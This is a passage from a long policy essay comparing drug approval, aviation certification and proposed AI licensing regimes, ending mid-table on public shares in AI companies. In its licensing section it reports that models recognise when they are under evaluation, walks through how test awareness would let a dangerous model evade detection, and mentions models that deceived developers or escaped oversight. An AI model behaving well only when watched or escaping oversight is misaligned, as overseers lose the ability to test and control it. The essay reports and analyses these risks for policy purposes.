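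The expected-loss calculation is a good defence of the practice. People with a fatal disease and no treatment lose far more by waiting for a drug that works than by trying one that fails. Early HIV drugs, which the FDA approved based on blood tests, later saved many lives. But this defence depends on withdrawing the drugs that turn out not to work, and since late 2022 the FDA has been able to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

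Surrogates are also common outside this programme. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were ordinary approvals that extended a drug to new uses on surrogate evidence, according to a study in the medical journal *JAMA* covered in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. A company that receives ordinary approval has no automatic duty to confirm the benefit later.

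### Who pays for the reviews

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications. The fee for a full application is about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The money originally let the agency increase its review staff by 60%, and in exchange the agency committed to deadlines.

Reviews became faster. The average was more than 29 months in 1992, and the median approval now takes 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, also credits the fees with raising the share of new medicines approved first in the United States from 30% to about 70%. The fees' effect on that share is less certain, since other things about the industry changed over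 those decades.

A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency gains nothing from the fee itself by approving, and by law fees must supplement public money rather than replace it. The weak point comes every five years, when the programme is up for renewal and the FDA negotiates its deadlines and procedures with the industry that pays the fees. The agency would have to lay off reviewers if the programme lapsed, which makes it harder to refuse the industry's requests. The current deal expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA released proposed terms for the next one in August 2026, as Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* reports.

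Deadlines may also affect judgement. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs, although the FDA disputed some of their data. Congress could end the FDA's dependence on fees by paying for reviews from taxes, but it introduced the fees because tax-funded reviews were slow.

### Faster reviews and fewer trials since 2025

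The traditional standard for approval is two large controlled trials. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one trial, with supporting evidence, would be the default. The law had allowed this since 1997, and practice had already moved that way. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of studies supporting an approval fell to one in 2017 and stayed there.

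A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the 2.5% threshold, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. A stricter single trial could close part of this gap. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a trial with a threshold ten times as strict as usual, which a useless drug would have about a 1 in 400 chance of passing. Supporting evidence, such as laboratory data on how the drug works, can narrow the gap further, but its strength varies from drug to drug.

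The agency has also tried to speed up both the start of human testing and the final review. In June 2025 it announced vouchers, promising their holders a decision within one or two months on drugs that serve national priorities. A year later, in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), it proposed a pilot in which companies would prepare their first human trials with outside institutions, such as university hospitals or contract research firms. Contract research firms depend on drug companies for their income, so the pilot could extend the industry's influence to the start of testing.

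The FDA lost many staff in 2025 and had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It has had only acting commissioners since Marty Makary resigned in May, and some analysts expect that to continue until President Trump's term ends (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Any delay caused by the staff shortage keeps drugs off the market longer, which gives the industry and patients a reason to press for lighter reviews.

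## How aviation is kept safe: certificates, delegation and accident investigation

An airliner, like a medicine, needs official approval before it goes into service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, then the factory, each finished aircraft, the airline, the pilots and the mechanics. Accident investigators and pilots who report their own mistakes also do much to keep flying safe, though neither group can compel anyone to act.

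### A certificate for each layer

| Certificate | Holder | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The designer | The design meets the FAA's safety standards |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer | Its staff, factory and quality checks can turn out copies that match the design |
| Airworthiness certificate | Each aircraft | This particular aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly |
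| Operating certificate | The airline | It can train crews, maintain aircraft and run flights safely |
| Pilot and mechanic certificates | Individuals | They have the necessary knowledge and skill |
| Repair station certificate | A workshop | It has the tools and trained people to repair the parts it handles |

The FAA's *How it Works* sets out seven phases in which the maker and the FAA work through a new design together. The process commonly takes more than five years. Once a factory has its own approval, the maker can get an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*.

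Separate certificates let the FAA act against the part of the system that failed. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, investigators traced a faulty sensor to a workshop in Florida. The FAA found that the workshop could not show it had the right equipment and qualified staff, and revoked its certificate.

### One in a billion

The FAA sorts possible failures by how much harm they would do, and sets a stricter limit for the worse ones. These are the limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), as average probabilities per flight hour:

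| Severity | Typical result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or distress among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore limited Concorde's systems as a whole to one such accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one per billion flight hours for each. So the limit applies to each kind of failure, not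 to the whole aircraft, and it depends on a rough guess about how many kinds there are. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no maker can check the figure by test flying. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts instead. Suppose an aircraft stays controllable as long as either of two hydraulic pumps works:

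- The main pump fails once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
- The backup fails at the same rate, but nobody notices until mechanics inspect it, every 1,000 hours. Just before an inspection, the chance that it has already failed is 1,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻³.
- If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which just meets the limit.

Now suppose that 1% of the main pump's failures come from something that also destroys the backup, such as contaminated fluid. That adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸, which raises the total to about eleven times the limit. Inspecting the backup more often would barely help, because almost all of the risk comes from the shared cause.

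The FAA counts two failures as one unless the maker can show that they are independent, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely. Makers run pipes and wires along separate routes and look for anything that could disable several systems at once, such as a fire or a shared sensor. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa and disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. The crew steered with the remaining engines, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

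Since 2024 the FAA has also limited hidden failures directly. In one of its worked examples, two failures have a combined probability of about one in a billion, but the design still breaks the rule because the hidden failure would be present 0.4% of the time, above the 0.1% limit.

Some risks cannot be calculated this way. Software has no wear rate to measure, so the FAA looks at how carefully the maker developed and checked it. The agency also considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of pilot error. The maker may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure if they can recognise it and the response would not overload them. AI developers who combine several safeguards have a similar problem, because the safeguards may fail for the same reason. A model and the monitor that watches it may both miss the same attack, especially if they had similar training, so multiplying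 their failure rates would be misleading.

### Approval by the maker's own staff

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays its authorised representatives, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. A carmaker that certifies its own cars, by contrast, acts only for itself. In 2026, some members of Congress proposed placing government evaluators inside AI companies, which is roughly the reverse of delegating to company employees.

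Delegation relies on the people who know the aircraft best, but their careers depend on the company they are checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had faced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner it first approved in 1967.

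The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a false reading set MCAS off more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed 189 people. In March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 more.

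Democratic staff in Congress traced who had known about the danger in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020):

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows about four seconds. | Nothing that the committee could find, although at least four representatives knew |
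| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed. | No sign that the representative passed this on |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. | The officials who agreed to the omission learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
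| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation. Colleagues discounted them. | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAXs. It planned to wait until 2020 for the fix. | The representative who accepted the delay did not tell the FAA |

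Even the chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 redesign, did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. The discounts could have cost Boeing up to nearly $400 million.

The one-in-a-billion standard should have ruled out relying on a single sensor. But Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and correct it within seconds, so it classed the failure as less than catastrophic and the standard did not apply. The people who had seen evidence against that assumption did not tell the regulator.

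It is less clear that anyone was required to share this information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concedes that some of these failures to share it broke no FAA rule. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. So enforcing the existing rules more strictly would probably not have been enough.

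Replacing Boeing's representatives with government officials would not have solved everything, because FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, for instance on lightning protection for the 787. After the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded the MAX before the United States did.

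### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made several changes to delegation and design approval:

- Makers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.
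- The FAA approves the individual representatives, who can speak to its staff directly, and managers who interfere with them face fines.
- Employees of aircraft makers have legal protection against retaliation if they report safety problems.

The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not approve an airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two of Boeing's MAX models missed the deadline. Congress exempted them, but in return required an additional source of data on the aircraft's angle and a way to silence false stall warnings. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified the larger of the two, the MAX 10, in October 2026, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Airlines have three years to refit the aircraft they already fly.

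Boeing has regained the delegated powers it lost. The FAA stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not put its bolts back, and the FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month. The agency nevertheless renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025. That September it let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors (FAA, 2025). After eight months in which Boeing and the FAA made similar findings, the FAA (2026) returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026. By then the production cap had risen to 47 a month, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

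Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test routine inspections, although Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The test covered only checks on finished aircraft, whereas delegation had failed on the MAX during design approval. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs, as Boeing did when it added MCAS to a design from 1967.

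### Investigators without power

An agency that approved a design has a reason not to blame it for a crash, so in the United States a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates air accidents. It can demand evidence and publish what it finds, but it cannot write rules, fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The FAA must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days and may reject them. Courts cannot use the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute them.

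The board's independence mattered after January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport and killed 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA had these data but had not acted on them, and a year after the collision the board named the FAA's placement of the helicopter route as a cause.

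The NTSB can only recommend changes, and its recommendations can take a long time to have any effect. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) says that the 2024 rule limiting hidden failures responds to NTSB recommendations from 1999, 2002 and 2014. An advisory group had finished its proposals in 2010, and Europe adopted them in 2020. The FAA can move faster on a particular aircraft model. For example, it ordered a new rudder system for existing 737s in 2002, after two fatal crashes in the 1990s.

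### Reporting your own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines.

The FAA responded with a reporting scheme, but pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend them. In 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names before it shares a report. If a pilot reports within ten days, the FAA will normally waive any penalty for an accidental violation, provided the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

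The scheme has collected more than two million reports. They can reveal a confusing chart or a badly placed switch before it kills anyone, but because they are voluntary, they do not measure how often a mistake happens.

### Who runs air traffic control

Air traffic control, which keeps aircraft apart, is a public service in most countries. In the United States, the FAA both runs and regulates it. Canada separated the two roles in 1996, when it sold its system for C$1.5 billion to Nav Canada, a non-profit company without shareholders. Airlines and other users fund the company through fees, and the transport ministry regulates its safety.

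Supporters of the Canadian model argue that a company with its own income can replace old equipment without waiting for a yearly budget, and that a regulator is stricter with an outside body than with its own colleagues. Opponents fear that airlines would dominate such a company and neglect small airports and private pilots. A bill to copy the model in the United States failed in 2017. In 2005, the US Government Accountability Office looked at Canada and four other countries with similar reforms and found no sign that safety had suffered. This suggests that either arrangement can be safe, as long as an independent body checks the operator.

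### Why aviation could learn

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that a passenger boarding an airliner in 1968–77 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying. By 2018–22 the chance had fallen to 1 in 13.7 million, even though that period includes both MAX crashes. Progress is not steady. In 2025 an Air India crash killed 260 people, as well as the 67 deaths near Washington.

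Design certificates cannot explain all of the improvement. Airlines around the world fly the same models, yet the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than 30 times that in the safest group. Training, maintenance, airports and local oversight must account for much of that gap.

The large number of flights also helps. Airlines make about 40 million a year, so a fault that appears once in a million flights turns up about 40 times a year, usually without killing anyone because another layer of protection works. Flight recorders preserve the details, and many airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights. Waiting for crashes would be much slower. To show with 95% confidence that a new model has fewer than one fatal crash per million flights, its operators would need about three million flights without a fatal crash. A fleet of 350 jets, each making five flights a day, would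 take almost five years to make that many.

Near misses help prevent accidents only if the next crew learns what happened. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed the nose of the same aircraft down on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the tail control, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry listed several warnings but left out that step, and the next day's crew did not know about it.

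AI developers can also learn from plenty of everyday use, because their servers can record how people use their models and where the models fail. That should help with common failures. It would help much less with a disaster that had no smaller versions beforehand, and waiting for a disaster to reveal a design fault would be a terrible approach if it could harm a whole country.

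## Licensing advanced AI: what it would require and what it leaves out

If advanced AI required a licence, a company could not release a model, or perhaps even train or use it, until an authority approved. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a law. But three bills in Congress would let officials block a dangerous model, and since June 2026 the Trump administration has in practice decided when some models may be released.

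Licensing became a popular idea in 2023, when OpenAI publicly favoured it for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Some proposals borrowed from drug approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew lessons from the FDA in *Safe before sale* (2023). Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell found in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the FDA's approach suited AI poorly in several ways. Officials would struggle to define the product, nobody could reliably estimate the likelihood of harm, and several companies often build and deploy a single system together.

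After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a strict safety bill, in September 2024, the state bills that followed focused more on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. In Congress, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal still proposed licensing. It would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would also have had 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains.

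### The five parts of a licence

An AI licence would need five things that the regimes for cars, medicines and aircraft all have, despite their many differences: a trigger for review, a requirement for evidence, someone who decides, a way to monitor the product in use, and a sanction.

Most proposals use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need review. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three current bills, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later substantial changes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour.

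That threshold singles out rich developers, but it can miss capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). That is about a twenty-fifth of what it would take to reach the threshold on similar chips. The alternative is to cover any model that matches or exceeds the best available, but then a model could drop out of review once competitors overtook it, even though it was just as dangerous as before.

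The evidence could include tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons or break into computers, attempts to get round its safeguards, and a written argument that the company's precautions are good enough. The authority would also have to decide who runs the tests. A market of private assessors would have to be built from scratch, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favours private verifiers, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers would adapt faster than the law can. Competition might also encourage developers to shop for a lenient verifier, much as a European carmaker can choose where to apply for approval.

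The person who decides on licenses would have enormous power over the industry. Under the July FRONTIER Act, that person would have been an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary without a Senate vote, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. This may have been a drafting error, since the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries.

After release, developers would have to report serious incidents. The July bill sets a 72-hour deadline, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An earlier federal draft defined incidents without requiring actual harm, so it would have covered some near misses, but unlike state laws it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

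The available sanctions range from fines to a shutdown. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Neither measure can recall a model whose weights are already public.

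### The law in December 2026

The main laws on frontier developers in Europe and the United States let a company release a model without asking first.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Trigger | Any general-purpose model, with extra duties normally starting at 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
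| Evidence | Technical documents, plus tests and risk assessments for the largest models | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | A published safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Who decides on release | The company | The company | The company |
| After release | Reports of serious incidents | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incident reports within 72 hours |
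| Sanction | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European fines are by far the heaviest. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than an 800,000th of OpenAI's value in March 2026. The state laws mostly work by making companies publish their safety plans, so that journalists, employees and courts can hold the companies to them. They do not set a maximum level of risk for models.

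The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

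Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic disabled both worldwide for most of June, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). Four members of Congress from both parties asked the department to cite its legal authority and give its criteria for lifting the controls, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

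The government next asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, against releasing the model without approval. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system in all but name. That seems right about its effect on companies, since a developer that had watched Anthropic lose almost three weeks of sales from two models would be unlikely to refuse a request. But the system lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable in other industries. A drug company that the FDA turns down can read the standard it failed to meet, but the administration kept its review framework secret after finishing it in August. In October, it was still unclear which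 models the framework covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps because the president's family had invested in the competitor. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes a law that would allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and let companies go to court. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, also calls for a statute with clear standards.

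SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord in September and agreed in December to deadlines for carrying it out. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The technical controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and nothing has been made public about what the accord requires if they find a problem.

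### Three bills and one company's plan

Each of the three main bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

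| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Outside testers, with evaluators inside the companies |
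| Control before release | None through binding safety standards | Approval applies to release | Tests before a company uses a model internally | Government can block risky training |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Officials can limit growth in capabilities or in the resources that go into development | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

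Only the MONITOR Act would create a licence in the strict sense, because a company could not release its model if the regulator did not respond. But Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would regulate more of a company's internal work, and its power to require human oversight could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also add civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Developers would be liable for some harms under the Act.

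None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, senators were negotiating a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Still, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one.

### Why AI is harder to license than a pill

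Regulators have no agreed standard for approving a frontier model. Car standards must use objective terms, drug trials have a threshold for statistical error, and aircraft designers work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI testers can measure whether a model helps a novice with one step of making a virus. However, they cannot estimate with any confidence how much that help raises the chance of an attack, and no government has said what chance it would accept.

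Without a defined standard for passing, a regulator might approve almost nothing if it demanded proof of safety, or almost everything if it had to prove danger. The SAFE AI Act would leave officials to write the standards. This is sensible given how fast the tests are changing, but it means nobody can yet say how strict the law would be.

Models can also detect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The model gained this ability through training, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test.

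Suppose a test would catch a dangerous model 90% of the time if the model suspected nothing, but never if it suspected a test and behaved well. If the model suspected a test 96% of the time, the chance of catching it would be 0.04 × 0.9, or 3.6%. A hundred such tests would together catch it about 97% of the time if they were independent, but they would not be independent if the same clue revealed them all as tests.

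That calculation is a worst case, because a model that identifies a scenario as a likely test does not necessarily behave differently, and the institute's figure does not show that this one did. Testers can make scenarios more realistic or look for warning signs inside the model. Even so, a good test result is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a brake or a pill, so a licence would have to rely more on monitoring models in real use.

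By then the model may already have caused harm because, unlike a drug sitting in a laboratory, it can do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it to write code. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate about AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They asked for models to be examined before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. Approval under the MONITOR Act would come too late to meet that request, while the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use. Amodei's plan could let officials intervene even earlier, during training, though they would then be judging an unfinished model.

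The FDA handles a similar problem by reviewing a drug before the first human trial as well as before sale. An AI regulator could likewise do a light check before a large training run and a heavier one before anyone uses the resulting model. It would need to know about the run in advance, which is easier for AI than for many industries because few companies have enough chips for one.

Review speed is another difficulty. The government took 12 days to clear GPT-5.6 after its limited preview. If the FDA's standard ten-month review had applied from the day of the preview, the public would have had to wait until late April 2027, by which time the developer would probably have moved on to a better model. But quicker reviews leave less time to find rare faults. Developers also update models constantly, so a licence would need a rule for when an updated model counts as a new one. Boeing's addition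 of MCAS to a 1967 design shows that a change that looks small on paper can have serious consequences.

Legislation would also be slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. The delay is less alarming because the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but officials would be using that power before most of the testing system was in place.

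A national licence also has limited reach. Independent assessments in mid-2026 put the leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the best American ones, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. If the United States refused to license a dangerous model, a foreign company might offer something similar within a year. That delay could still be useful, for example to fix software that the model had learned to attack, but a longer delay would require other countries to refuse to license such models too.

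### Would a licence protect the biggest companies?

Critics say licensing would protect the leading companies. An established developer can pay for lawyers and testers and sell its old model while it waits for approval of the new one, whereas a start-up with a single product earns nothing during the wait. The large companies also know the officials and help write the standards. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

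Supporters reply that a licence need only cover companies that are already very large. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies", and its duties varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The costs support this reply, because a company that can pay for a large training run can also pay for a review. If a review cost as much as the FDA's fee of $4.7 million, it would add about 3% to the cost of a $140 million training run.

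The reply weakens as chips get cheaper, because smaller companies will cross any fixed threshold, and Congress would have to keep raising it or accept that more of them need a licence. Exempting companies with low revenue could exempt too many, because a well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. A modest fee does not help a newcomer that runs out of money while waiting for a licence. Binding deadlines for the regulator would help more, although the FDA's experience suggests that they can lead to rushed decisions.

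It is also not obvious that big developers want strict licences. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. A company that hoped to use licensing against its competitors would presumably have asked for a tougher law. The draft is better evidence for a different kind of capture, in which companies support regulation and then weaken it. The usual defences against that are public standards and a regulator that does not depend on the industry's goodwill, and they are worth having whether or not licensing entrenches incumbents.

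### What a good licence would still not do

Even if Congress created a well-designed licensing system and the regulator made good decisions, the profits from approved models would still go to the developers and their shareholders. Those profits might rise, since a company with one of the few approved models would face less competition. A licence could carry a fee, but the FDA's fees pay for drug reviews and don't share drug companies' profits with patients.

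Licensing also does not let a government choose what companies work on. The FDA can reject an antibiotic, but it cannot make companies develop new ones, and drug companies have largely left the field because new antibiotics earn so little. Similarly, an AI regulator could refuse to license a model that lacked safeguards, but it could not direct a developer's researchers to study how models deceive people or to build a tutor for a language with few speakers. The government would have to pay for that work or do it itself.

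Public services would still buy from the same few suppliers. A hospital that disliked the price or terms of the licensed models would have no alternative, and each licence the regulator refused would leave it with fewer models to choose from. Even a strict regulator might hesitate to withdraw a model that many hospitals relied on.

Finally, requiring a licence does not give the government the expertise to assess models. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a pre-release check has force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department, has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI had too few people, a strict licence would delay safe models, and a rule that allowed release after a deadline would let dangerous ones through. An understaffed CAISI could also hand the work to the developers'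 own employees, as the FAA did with most of the 737 MAX. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would learn a great deal from working inside the companies, but the government would first have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that developers want to hire.

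## Public shares in AI companies

Unlike a licence, shares in a company give a government part of the profits and may give it a say in the company's research plans. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of every large American AI company, OpenAI discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, and President Trump spoke warmly of a public "partnership" with the companies but did not publish a plan.

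### Four ways to get shares

| Method | What the government pays | Who bears the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Cash | Taxpayers, who get an asset in return | The Pentagon's $400 million stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner |
| Conversion of a grant | Money it had already promised as a grant | The company's other shareholders | The government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel |
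| Donation | Nothing | The company's other shareholders | OpenAI's reported offer of 5% |
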